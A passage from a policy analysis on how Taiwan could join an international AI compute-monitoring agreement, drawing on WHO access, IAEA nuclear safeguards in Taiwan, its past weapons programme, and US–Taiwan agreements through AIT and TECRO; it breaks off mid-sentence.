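Beijing says it approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO technical activities in the year before the 2026 assembly. It did not say how many had applied, so the figure gives little idea of how open the meetings are.

In January 2009, three months before Taiwan's first invitation to the assembly, WHO accepted a contact point in Taipei under the International Health Regulations. According to *‘Taipei’ gets direct link to WHO unit* (Hsu, 2009), Taiwan could now communicate with WHO about major outbreaks without going through Beijing. The former attaché disputed this in 2011, saying that Taiwan had to notify Beijing first. China's foreign ministry now says that Taiwan can report to WHO and receive information promptly, but Palau argued at the 2026 assembly that Taiwan's exclusion delays information sharing.

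The SARS epidemic killed 81 people in Taiwan. When the first cases appeared, Taiwan's lack of formal relations with WHO delayed official contact and blocked some direct help. Taiwan could still run its own hospitals and disease controls. According to Herington and Lee, Taiwanese health officials regarded WHO's expertise as useful rather than essential.

In 2013, the head of Taiwan's aviation authority said it had difficulty getting safety information from ICAO. Taiwan published its own flight information online for anyone to use. An ICAO consultant said Taiwan should send such data through China, but she denied that it did so.

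### Taiwan in AI forums

The UN's AI bodies exclude Taiwan's government but leave some room for individuals to take part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, chosen from nearly 2,700 applicants. Chiang Tai-chin, who directs a Japan research centre at a Taiwanese economic institute, writes in a newspaper column that Japan has an expert on the panel, while Taiwan is a "rules taker". Panellists serve as individuals, so a Taiwanese scientist could in principle join but could not make commitments on Taipei's behalf.

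The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations invited all 193 member states and let companies, academics and other groups register. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Taiwan could not send a member state's delegation, but a Taiwanese company or university could apply to attend. It is unclear whether any did.

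Outside the UN, governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023. Taiwan did not sign the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, or the 2025 Paris statement, both of which China signed. Taiwan was also not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. China was not among the network's ten members when it began in 2024, so a Chinese veto inside the network cannot explain Taiwan's absence.

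Taiwan has done better in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. It has been an observer since 2023 and co-signed three of the coalition's joint statements in 2025, including one on AI and human rights, according to *International AI Initiatives* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The United States has also involved Taiwan in Pax Silica, its partnership on AI supply chains. China belongs to neither group. The coalition's statements are not binding, so they offer little guidance on how Taiwan could accept inspections under an agreement that included China.

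### Why yearly invitations would not work for chips

The parties to a compute agreement could invite Taiwan each year to attend their meetings and supply TSMC's production records. This would be easier to negotiate than membership. Beijing might accept it because Beijing could withdraw its approval later, but that would be the main weakness for the other parties.

When the health assembly excludes Taiwan, most of the direct cost falls on Taiwan, but a break in chip monitoring would affect every party. In the earlier example, a batch of 10,000 AI chips could complete a prohibited training run in about 28 hours. If Taiwan made five million such chips a year, a round number for illustration, one missed year would leave

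5,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 500

batches of that size outside the registry. A new invitation the following year would not recover the missing records. Inspectors would have to find the chips after TSMC had shipped them, possibly to several countries.

Beijing would have some reason to let the invitations continue, since it would want to know how many chips American companies were buying. But it could threaten to stop them after an election in Taiwan, or ask for concessions each time. Taipei could also refuse an invitation because of its wording. It accepted Chan's last letter under protest, but stayed away from the WTO's 2026 conference in Cameroon after a dispute over the name on its delegates' papers.

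Invitations could still be useful for workshops and technical advice, where missing a year does less harm. For monitoring, WHO's contact point in Taipei is a better model than the seat at its assembly. The contact point did not need a new invitation each year, and by Beijing's account it still worked in 2026, a decade after Taiwan's last invitation to the assembly. A chip registry could receive TSMC's records through a permanent office in Taipei, whether or not Taiwan had a seat at that year's meeting. But WHO's contact point only passes on information, and a compute agreement would also need a lasting right to send inspectors into the fabs.

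## Nuclear safeguards in Taiwan without membership of the IAEA

The IAEA already has a lasting right to send inspectors into sites in Taiwan. It began checking nuclear facilities there in the 1960s and continued after Taiwan lost its seat at the agency in 1971. Its inspectors count nuclear material, monitor it with cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the operator's records. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting these checks, known as *safeguards*, for chips.

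### Three agreements

In 1955 the United States agreed to supply Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material for peaceful purposes, and it kept the right to check how Taiwan used them. The two governments later asked the IAEA to take over the checks. All three signed an agreement for this in 1964 (*The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement*, INFCIRC/72), and two more agreements followed.

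| Document | Signed | Parties | What it covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/72 | 21 September 1964 | IAEA, Taipei, United States | Items under the 1955 US agreement | Replaced in 1971 |
| INFCIRC/133 | 13 October 1969 | IAEA, Taipei | A Canadian research reactor and its material | When nothing remains to safeguard |
| INFCIRC/158 | 6 December 1971 | IAEA, Taipei, United States | US-supplied items and what Taiwan makes with them | With the US supply agreement, or on six months' notice |

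Some summaries confuse the first and third agreements. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*, a web page from Taiwan's nuclear regulator, dates INFCIRC/158 to 1964. The full text, in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), gives the date as 1971, as does a US government listing, the Monthly Catalog's *Atomic energy, application of safeguards by IAEA to United States-China cooperation agreement*. The mistake is understandable because the 1971 agreement replaced the 1964 one and took over its list of items. But the correct date shows that Taipei signed six weeks after the UN General Assembly voted to expel it, which is the most useful fact for a compute agreement.

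Another error is the claim in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* that Taiwan promised in the 1971 agreement to comply with the NPT. The agreement's text does not mention that treaty.

The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency and the Republic* (1969) covers a research reactor that Taiwan was buying from Canada, the reactor's fuel and heavy water, and any nuclear material produced in it. Canada could notify the IAEA of its shipments but is not a party to the agreement. The agreement has no end date and no withdrawal clause, and it lapses only when the IAEA has ended safeguards on the reactor and all the material on its main list. Canada recognised Beijing in 1970, before the reactor was running, but the IAEA's right to inspect did not depend on relations between Ottawa and Taipei.

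### How the 1971 agreement works

The agreement relies on an inventory of items that Taiwan may not use to further any military purpose. When an American company ships uranium fuel to a reactor in Taiwan, for example, the two governments jointly notify the IAEA, normally within two weeks of the fuel's arrival. The agency then has 30 days to add the fuel to the inventory or explain that it cannot apply safeguards to it.

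The fuel goes into Category I of the inventory, and the reactor into Category II for as long as it contains the fuel. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which can be used in weapons. The plutonium counts as Category I from the moment it forms, even if Taiwan has not yet reported it. If Taiwan moves the plutonium to a laboratory, the laboratory joins Category II while the plutonium is there. Uranium from another country also joins the inventory if Taiwan processes it in American equipment. Category III holds material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards or on which it has suspended them.

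Taiwan must get the IAEA's acceptance before moving Category I items to a facility that the agency has not already accepted. Taiwan can send them to a third country only if the IAEA, or an inspectorate whose safeguards the IAEA accepts, will watch them there.

The inventory therefore grows as Taiwan uses the items on it. Its weakness is that it never covers a plant with no connection to a listed item. Under the NPT, by contrast, a state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material, whatever the source.

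The United States suspended its right to inspect items while they are on the inventory. If the IAEA can no longer ensure that an item is not serving a military purpose, the item automatically comes off the inventory and the United States regains its right to inspect it. The IAEA may also share what it knows about the item with the United States. Taiwan therefore cannot escape inspection by obstructing the IAEA, because American inspectors would be entitled to take over.

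The IAEA's Board of Governors decides whether a government has broken the agreement. If so, it first calls on that government to put matters right. If that fails, the Board can use its powers under the agency's statute, which include cutting off assistance, demanding the return of supplies and reporting the case to the UN Security Council. The statute also lets the Board suspend a member's rights, but this has not applied to Taiwan since it ceased to be a member.

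Taiwan, though not a member of the IAEA, can on paper challenge the agency before a neutral tribunal. Any of the three parties can take a dispute to arbitration if talks fail. When all three are involved, each names an arbitrator, and those three choose two more. If a party does not name one within 30 days, any party may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The tribunal decides by majority and its decision is binding, but the Board can order that its own decisions take effect until the tribunal rules.

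Under the agreement, the United States also promises not to use the plutonium and similar material it receives from Taiwan to further any military purpose. A second inventory covers this material.

The safeguards last for the term of the US–Taiwan supply agreement, but any party can end them earlier with six months' notice. Plutonium produced in Taiwan, however, stays under safeguards until the IAEA releases it under the ordinary rules, so Taiwan could not build up a stock under inspection and then withdraw to make weapons.

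### Losing the seat and keeping the inspectors

The Board approved the request for the third agreement on 23 February 1971, while Taipei still represented China at the IAEA. Resolution 2758 followed in October, and the three parties signed on 6 December. Three days later the Board recognised Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China in the agency. The text that the IAEA circulated in March 1972 still referred to Taipei's government as the "Republic of China".

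Since then the IAEA has treated its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental, while continuing to apply both agreements. This is legally untidy, because the preamble to the IAEA agreement on the research reactor relies on the agency's power to apply safeguards "at the request of a State". Nobody rewrote the texts to fit Taiwan's new position, but Taipei continued to admit IAEA inspectors.

The arrangement has survived two more diplomatic changes. In 1979 the United States moved its embassy's work to the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT). American nuclear experts visited Taiwan without trouble that May and found the staff "highly cooperative", according to declassified papers described in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). Beijing joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols*)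 and gained a say in the agency's decisions, but inspections in Taiwan continued.

The IAEA uses compromise wording for Taiwan, which is in its inspection system but not in its count of states. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, with "And Taiwan, China" added in a footnote to that number. In another footnote, the IAEA states that the names in the report imply no opinion on the legal status of any territory or its authorities.

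In 1998 Taiwan's regulator agreed to wider inspections in an exchange of letters with the IAEA. This expanded the safeguards considerably without a new treaty or a new dispute about who could sign one. The measures came from the model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA drew up after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. It requires governments to report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit places that hold no declared nuclear material. Beijing signed its own protocol at the end of 1998, and it came into force in 2002. The Nuclear Safety Commission also describes unannounced inspections, and since 1995 it has posted a nuclear expert to Taiwan's office in Austria to work with the IAEA.

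A 1972 agreement replaced the 1955 US supply agreement on which INFCIRC/158 rests. In June 2014, an agreement signed by AIT and its Taiwanese counterpart, TECRO, replaced the 1972 one. The 2014 agreement has no fixed end date and prohibits Taiwan from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel (separating out the plutonium), the two main routes to material for a bomb. INFCIRC/158 allows for such changes by defining the supply agreement as the 1955 one or any "new superseding agreement", without specifying who must sign the new one. On that wording, two technically private offices could maintain the supply agreement on which the IAEA's inspections depend.

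The IAEA's strongest finding about a country, known as the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material there has remained in peaceful use. It drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2024, according to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The IAEA first reached it for Taiwan in its report on 2006, and Taiwan's regulator has announced the same result in later years. The conclusion depends on the IAEA's access as well as the country's compliance. In a statement on the results for 2025, the European Union regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to draw the conclusion for Ukraine, while praising the Ukrainian authorities' cooperation. A war or blockade could similarly prevent the IAEA from drawing it for Taiwan.

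### The secret weapons programme

Between the 1960s and 1988, Taiwan used sites under IAEA inspection to try to acquire the means to make nuclear weapons. The programme began after China's first nuclear test, in October 1964. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Taiwan*, the military's plan called for a heavy-water reactor, a plant to make heavy water and another to separate plutonium. Taiwan put its civilian nuclear research institute, INER, inside the same security perimeter as the military institute that drew up the plan.

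The Canadian reactor was central to this effort, despite the 1969 agreement. Burr notes that it was the same model as the reactor that supplied plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1972 the CIA estimated that Taiwan's reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Taiwan still needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. The Taipei Times, citing US documents, reported that when American diplomats asked about such a plant in the early 1970s, Taiwan's foreign minister did not tell them that Taiwan had already signed a contract with a German firm. He gave up the plan only after they confronted him.

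Inspectors found some of the most important evidence. In 1976 the head of IAEA safeguards, Rudolph Rometsch, visited the reactor and related sites and saw signs that INER might be preparing to reprocess fuel. The next year someone, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American official about an exit from the reactor's spent-fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Workers could have removed fuel through it unchecked, but inspectors had found no proof that they did. The inspectors blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation more than their own methods.

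Under US pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in September 1976 to stop all work related to reprocessing. An American team that visited in January 1977 found that INER's research was much more useful for weapons than for generating electricity. In March Washington demanded that Taiwan suspend operation of the reactor, hand over its plutonium and place all present and future nuclear facilities under the US supply agreement. Chiang accepted. The last demand would have closed the main gap in the inventory, because it covered facilities wherever their equipment and material came from.

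The secret 1977 agreement did not end Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme. In 1978 American inspectors suspected secret enrichment work at the military institute, whose director had not wanted to let them in. Chiang promised again that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons, but complained that Washington was treating it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of a book on the subject, says ambiguities in the agreement left Taiwan room to continue. In 1985 the military chief Hau Pei-tsun ordered the institute to be ready to build weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so. Taiwan was also building a fairly large secret plant to separate plutonium.

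Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director and a CIA informant, exposed the plant and left for the United States in January 1988, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Washington made Taiwan abandon the plant and shut the reactor, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported both steps that March. Taiwan filled the plant with concrete, which took 50 trucks and most of the island's production that day.

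Burr writes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium at the new facility. That may also explain why the IAEA was not inspecting it. Under INFCIRC/158, a building falls into Category II when it contains listed material or equipment, and an unfinished plant equipped from other sources might contain neither. Taiwan's 1977 promises covered the facility, but Taiwan had made them to the United States, not to the IAEA.

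The United States mostly kept these disputes away from international bodies. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) notes that Washington never challenged the programme in multilateral forums. That let Taiwan's leaders back down without public humiliation, but other governments had to trust that Washington had dealt with the problem. Some facts came out much later. In 2004 the Associated Press reported that IAEA samples pointed to past plutonium experiments. A Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times that scientists had worked on plutonium as a possible reactor fuel, had not been separating it for weapons, and had stopped in the late 1970s.

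The episode is often described as a success for inspections without membership, and it eventually was. The Institute for Science and International Security says that the IAEA detected suspicious activity at several key points but missed some under a weak safeguards agreement. I think the inspectors supplied physical evidence from declared sites, while American spies found the hidden work and American pressure stopped it. The pressure worked because Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel, arms and trade.

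### An inventory for chips

The rules of INFCIRC/158 translate to chips fairly directly.

| Nuclear rule | Chip version |
|---|---|
| List each reactor and batch of fuel that the United States supplies | List each advanced lithography machine |
| List plutonium from the moment a listed reactor produces it | List each AI chip from the moment a fab makes it with a listed machine |
| List a laboratory while it holds listed material | List a packaging plant or data centre while it holds listed chips |
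| Exempt small amounts of material | Exempt chips for phones and cars |
| Revive US inspections if the IAEA cannot inspect | Revive the supplier's inspections if the technical body cannot inspect |

In the earlier example, TSMC makes 10,000 AI chips for a data centre in Japan. When ASML delivered a lithography machine to TSMC's fab, Taiwan and the Netherlands would jointly notify the inspectorate. The machine would be added to the inventory, and so would the fab for as long as the machine was there. Each AI chip from the fab would have its own entry from the day TSMC made it. TSMC could ship the batch only after inspectors confirmed that they could track it in Japan, where the chips would move to another inventory.

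The rule would cover more of the industry than its nuclear equivalent did. Taiwan could seek reactors and reprocessing plants from several countries, but every current leading-edge fab uses ASML's most advanced machines, so a list that started with those machines would cover all of those fabs. It would miss AI chips made with older equipment, and it would no longer cover every leading-edge fab if another company learned to build comparable machines.

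A literal copy of the plutonium rule would also include too much, because it would put hundreds of millions of phone processors on the inventory. The agreement would need a technical definition of an AI chip to exclude them, and inspectors would still have to see enough of the phone production to know that it was not a cover for something else.

A model article might read:

> **Inventory (illustration).** The Inspectorate shall list each lithography machine described in Annex III; each AI chip made with a listed machine, from the time it is made; and any facility while it contains such a machine or chip. A chip shall stay on the list, even if this Agreement ends, until the Inspectorate confirms its destruction or its transfer to another inventory.

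The last clause, which copies the rule on Taiwan's plutonium, is milder than the exit rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Taiwan could leave and keep its fabs, but chips it had already made would remain under inspection.

Safeguards under INFCIRC/158 could start with the items already listed under the 1964 agreement. But no inspectorate has recorded the lithography machines already in TSMC's fabs, so Taiwan would have to declare them all at the start of an AI compute agreement. Inspectors could check the declaration against ASML's sales and service records.

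The hole in Taiwan's fuel pond has an obvious equivalent in a fab, an exit that inspectors do not watch. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips of the H100's size. If 40 of them work, the 10,000-chip batch needs

10,000 ÷ 40 = 250 wafers,

which fit into ten of the carriers that fabs use to move them. TSMC's largest sites can process more than 100,000 wafers a month, so the batch would be less than 0.3 per cent of a month's work at such a site. An inspector who saw only the company's list of finished AI chips would not notice the loss. The inspectorate would need to count wafers as they entered and left, and to reconcile the totals with the number scrapped. It should also visit packaging plants that TSMC had not declared, as the IAEA can visit undeclared places under the Additional Protocol.

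Chang helped expose the reprocessing plant. Taiwan issued a warrant for his arrest, and he never returned. A chip agreement could also require Taiwan to protect engineers who report hidden production to the inspectorate, so that they would not have to work for a foreign intelligence service to be heard.

### Where chips differ

The nuclear arrangement predates Beijing's membership of the IAEA by twelve years. Inspectors were already working in Taiwan when Beijing joined, so Beijing only had to let them continue. It also had an interest in doing so, because the inspectors were helping to prevent Taiwan from acquiring nuclear weapons. A compute agreement, by contrast, would need Beijing's consent at the start.

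When Beijing joined the NPT in 1992, it declared Taiwan's earlier signature and ratification void. The United States nevertheless regards Taiwan as bound by the NPT, and according to Burr, it was already negotiating a confidential assurance to that effect in 1978. Inspections did not depend on this dispute because they rested on separate agreements. This is a good reason to keep a chip inspection agreement legally separate from the main AI compute treaty.

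Washington had power over Taiwan's nuclear programme because Taiwan depended on American supplies, and the United States could have stopped selling it reactor fuel without harming its own economy. In the chip trade, each depends on the other. The closest equivalent to reactor fuel is the supply of spare parts and servicing for lithography machines, without which a fab would gradually stop working. The Netherlands and the United States could put some pressure on Taiwan by withholding these, but they would also harm themselves.

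Burr describes a case from 1980 in which West German companies wanted to take part in Taiwan's reactor projects, and the IAEA told Bonn that their exports could go on the inventory under the trilateral agreement. American officials required that Washington and Taipei both approve each addition, that the promises Taiwan had made to the United States apply to the German items, and that the three governments settle what would happen if IAEA safeguards failed. The Netherlands could put its machines under a US–Taiwan chip agreement in the same way, without signing a state-to-state agreement with Taipei.

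Taiwan's nuclear sector was also easy to open to inspectors. It consisted of six power reactors and some research sites, and Taiwan shut the last operating reactor in May 2025. The reactors were largely of American design and supplied electricity for domestic use, whereas chip fabs make Taiwan's main export by methods that TSMC guards closely. The IAEA's rules let a government object to an individual inspector, and Taipei would surely want the same right in chip inspections, mainly to keep out inspectors from China. Beijing could hardly accept that unless it could exclude Taiwanese or American inspectors from its own sites.

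Taiwan's politics have also changed since the 1970s. Burr points out that its authoritarian leaders could then change nuclear policy without regard to public opinion. Chiang could simply order a laboratory closed. Today, Lai Ching-te would need the legislature to pass a law on inspections, which TSMC and its shareholders could challenge in court. An agreement that survived that process might be harder for a later president to abandon, but Washington could not obtain it through a few private meetings.

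Even at its best, the nuclear arrangement lets Taiwan ask for amendments but gives it no vote on the IAEA Board that decides whether it has complied. That is tolerable when the rules forbid something Taiwan says it does not want, such as nuclear weapons. Taiwan would have good reason to ask for a greater say in a body with power over its chip industry.

Setting up chip inspections before a compute agreement existed could reproduce the favourable timing of 1971. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could start an inventory as a condition of supplying lithography machines, with the supplier countries' inspectors in charge until an international body could replace them. Beijing's choice would then be closer to the one it had in 1984, between tolerating a system already in operation and trying to dismantle it. But it would have no reason to trust records kept by American inspectors,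 so it would probably demand a neutral inspectorate before signing. It might also see the arrangement, with some justification, as an attempt to settle Taiwan's place in the agreement without it.

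## US–Taiwan agreements through AIT and TECRO

The nuclear inspections in Taiwan depend on a supply agreement with the United States, which stopped recognising Taipei's government in 1979. Since then the two sides have made agreements through two technically private offices, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). If Taiwan could not join a compute agreement, the United States might join and use this channel to bring TSMC's fabs under the agreement's rules.

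### The Taiwan Relations Act

The Taiwan Relations Act became law in April 1979, and Congress backdated it to 1 January, the day official relations ended, to leave no gap. The act (reproduced with later notes in the U.S. Code's *Taiwan Relations*, 2024) requires American officials and courts to treat Taiwan largely as if recognition had never ended. Under section 3303, any federal law about foreign countries, states or governments also applies to Taiwan. If Congress funded chip inspections in "foreign countries", officials could spend the money in Taiwan without anyone having to decide whether it is a country.

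Section 3305 requires the president and federal agencies to make, carry out and enforce any agreement the law lets them make with Taiwan "by or through" AIT, a non-profit corporation registered in the District of Columbia. AIT's employees do not count as federal employees, but federal officials can leave their agencies to work there and have a right to return.

Section 3309 provides for a Taiwanese counterpart, set up by Taiwan. The president must find that this body has authority under Taiwan's law to give assurances on Taiwan's behalf. Bill Clinton made that finding for TECRO in a 1996 executive order, which also preserved the agreements TECRO had made under an earlier name. The United States has therefore formally accepted that TECRO, a private office, can bind Taiwan.

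Under section 3311, the Secretary of State must send Congress the text of every agreement AIT makes. If the president thinks publication would harm national security, the text goes only to the foreign affairs committees of the two houses, in secret. A chip agreement could use this route for an annex on TSMC's production lines. The president cannot use AIT to bypass Congress, because an AIT agreement needs the same review and approval as one that a federal agency signs directly.

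Congress also approved the continuation of every treaty and agreement in force between the two governments on 31 December 1978, "unless and until terminated in accordance with law". This kept the nuclear supply agreement in force, but the mutual defence treaty still ended because President Jimmy Carter had already given a year's notice to terminate it. Members of Congress sued, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had needed the Senate's consent. The act keeps agreements in force despite the loss of recognition, but it does not stop a president from ending one.

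### From negotiation to enforcement

The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) shows how the channel works and where it can stall. In April 2025 Washington proposed a 32 per cent tariff on Taiwanese goods, on top of existing duties, according to People News' *美301產能過剩調查台灣列最低級別 鄭麗君*. Washington then imposed 20 per cent. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, negotiated for Taipei, and the talks produced two documents.

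The first was a memorandum of understanding on investment, signed on 15 January 2026. Taiwan pledged that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and that its government would guarantee another $250 billion, according to Newsmax's *Taiwan Leader Calls US Trade Pact 'Pivotal'* (2026). In return, Taiwan's chips would get favourable treatment under any future American chip tariffs. The ART followed on 12 February and confirmed a general tariff of 15 per cent.

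Alexander Yui, Taiwan's representative in Washington, signed the ART for TECRO, and Ingrid Larson, who runs AIT's Washington office, signed it for AIT (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets*, 2026); no minister signed it.

The wording of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) is just as careful. The two offices are the parties, and each acts through a "Designated Representative": the Office of the US Trade Representative for AIT, and the Office of Trade Negotiations in Taiwan's cabinet for TECRO. The agreement calls Taiwan's government "the authorities of the territory represented by TECRO" and the United States "the territory represented by AIT". TECRO's territory is the customs territory that joined the WTO. The wording is clumsy, but it allows government ministries to accept obligations without calling Taiwan a state, and it would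 work equally well for a ministry that licenses fabs.

After signing, each side completes its own procedures and notifies the other. The agreement enters into force the day after the second notice. *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12* (Chung and Ho, 2026) reports that under Taiwan's Conclusion of Treaties Act, a treaty goes back to the responsible ministry if the legislature rejects or amends it, and the two sides may then have to renegotiate. Opposition parties control the legislature. The two main ones promised in February to speed up the trade pact's review, although the Kuomintang objected to a clause on raising defence spending above 3 per cent of GDP.

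That review has not begun, because the US side of the agreement lost its legal basis when the US Supreme Court ruled against the reciprocal tariffs later in February. Washington then opened two investigations under an older trade law to replace the tariffs. The first led to a 10 per cent duty on some Taiwanese goods in July. The second produced a recommendation on 25 November for a 15 per cent duty on Taiwan. People News reports that it also listed an alternative rate of 25 per cent if further consultations do not satisfy Washington. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

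Cheng is confident that the rate will return to 15 per cent. 聯合新聞網's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看* reports that the cabinet will send both documents to the legislature once the rate is final, and that the two sides agree they need not sign again. As of late November 2026, the ART is signed but not in force. The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told reporters, including Newtalk, that even after the ART takes effect, Taiwan will have to amend its tariff law before its own cuts apply.

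It is unclear whether Congress must approve the ART. The US Trade Representative's office called a similar agreement with Cambodia "legally binding", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *US Agreement with Cambodia to Enhance Certainty, Enforcement in Bilateral Trade*. The Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, has argued that such deals need no vote in Congress, though some members of Congress question this. AIT and TECRO signed an earlier trade agreement in June 2023. An act of Congress approving it became law that August, and the agreement came into force on 10 December 2024.

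Congress can also delay matters that need a change in federal law. A bill to prevent double taxation between the United States and Taiwan passed the House in January 2025 but was still pending in the Senate in November 2026, UDN reported.

The ART has no tribunal to settle disputes. A side that suspects a breach should seek talks "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. The United States would probably do so by imposing tariffs. Either side can leave on six months' notice. The United States may also terminate the ART if Taiwan enters into a digital trade agreement or a new bilateral free-trade agreement with a "covered nation", a category in American law that includes China.

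Once the ART is in force, American agencies will have to carry it out through AIT, within the powers Congress has given them. In Taiwan, a treaty that the legislature has approved has the same rank as a statute, as the constitutional court held in 1993. The ART's status in international law is less certain. A treaty in the strict sense is between states, and the US government takes no position on whether Taiwan is one. But the Vienna Convention recognizes that agreements with "other subjects of international law" can also be binding, and the two sides have carried out hundreds of agreements since 1979. The International Court of Justice is unlikely to settle the question, since it hears cases only between states.

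### Export controls in the ART

Article 5.2 of the ART is the closest the two sides have come to an agreement on compute. It requires Taiwan to align its export controls with American ones and to ensure that its companies do not supply what American companies are barred from supplying. Taiwan must also adopt further measures to stop advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and "advanced computing items" from reaching covered nations, and must back its controls with criminal penalties. Another paragraph requires Taiwan to align with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Washington has used that rule to stop TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei.

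Ching-Fu Lin, a Taiwanese law professor, argues in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* that chip controls in Taiwan have depended too much on TSMC's compliance with American rules, and that the ART would make both governments responsible for enforcement. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites a case from a few weeks after the signing, when American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them a Taiwanese national in its Taiwan office, with smuggling servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Lin describes Taiwan's alignment with American rules as a treaty obligation, but it will not be one until the ART enters into force. For now, Taiwan's controls rest on its own export law.

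Controls of this kind deny chips to China, whereas a compute agreement would count everyone's chips, including those of American companies. Article 5.2 does not require a registry or give inspectors the right to enter a fab.

The 2023 agreement, which is already in force, comes slightly closer to providing for inspections. It has articles on customs cooperation, the exchange of confidential information and "compliance visits", which the ART reaffirms. These articles concern customs offences, but negotiators could use them as a starting point for checks on chip shipments.

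Article 5.2 could also hinder a compute agreement. It bars Taiwan from entering into "any agreements, partnerships, or other similar arrangements" on science and technology, especially AI, with the authorities of "countries of concern". The article on definitions does not define that phrase, but it most likely refers to China. If Taiwanese and Chinese officials worked together on a standard for chip identifiers, a future American administration could call it a breach.

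The ART's duty to align with American export controls could cause a more serious conflict. Suppose a compute agreement presumed approval for chip sales between its members, including China, while Washington kept its own controls. The compute agreement could then permit TSMC to sell chips to a Chinese company while the ART required Taipei to block the sale. AIT and TECRO can amend the ART in writing, so they could add an exception for the compute agreement, but they would need to do so before Taiwan took on the new duties.

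### Why Taiwan has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration

The US government launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build AI supply chains among countries it trusts. Members commit to reducing excessive dependencies, including on China, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan signed a joint statement on the Pax Silica declaration and on economic security.

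By November, 25 signatories had joined the declaration, including the European Union, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Voice of America (2026) reported that the State Department lists Taiwan separately, as a "Non-Signatory Participant" that supports the declaration's principles through the joint statement. Taiwan still takes part in meetings, and its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, attended the June summit in Washington.

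The State Department describes Taiwan's status but does not explain it. The reason is more likely to be recognition than Taiwan's own views, since Taiwan has endorsed the principles in writing. Taiwan would have to sign the declaration alongside governments that have no official relations with it. Signing together would not amount to recognition, but some of those governments might still want to avoid an argument with Beijing. The joint statement needed only one other signature, from a government that already had a legal channel for dealing with Taiwan. Washington may also have wanted to protect its own talks with Beijing. China is not a member and could not veto Taiwan's signature, so any caution came from inside the group.

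Pax Silica includes some of the governments that a chip inventory would need, among them South Korea and, since June, the Netherlands. The June summit also introduced PaxPass, a platform that will combine cargo verification with faster customs clearance for trusted shipments. The United States has committed $50 million to the platform. If PaxPass recorded AI chips' serial numbers, it could supply some of a registry's data. But Beijing would be very unlikely to accept records from a group that exists partly to reduce dependence on China.

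### What Washington could promise for Taiwan

The United States could promise other governments only what Taiwan had already agreed to give it. For example, if Taiwan agreed to report TSMC's production but not to admit inspectors, the United States could not offer inspections, because American officials have no right to enter a Taiwanese fab.

The United States could word its promise in two ways. It could guarantee that every AI chip made in Taiwan would be in the registry. Other parties could then hold a state to account, but the United States would be in breach whenever a failure by TSMC or Taipei left chips out, even though it does not run the factories. Alternatively, it could promise only to enforce its own agreement with Taiwan. It would then take less risk, but the other parties would depend on how hard it chose to press Taipei.

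Suppose inspectors in Japan found 10,000 AI chips from Taiwan that were missing from the registry. Japan and China would complain to Washington, which would consult Taipei and could then impose tariffs. By then the chips could already have finished a prohibited training run. The threat of tariffs is also not a strong guarantee, because they would hurt the United States too. Newsmax reports that the US trade deficit with Taiwan has grown largely due to imports of advanced AI chips.

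The ART contains a better model in its article on intellectual property. Taiwan must adopt laws that comply with the substantive terms of 13 international treaties, including the Berne Convention on copyright. It does not belong to the UN agency that administers most of them. Negotiators could bring the rules of a compute agreement into a US–Taiwan agreement in the same way, and add a right for others to enforce them:

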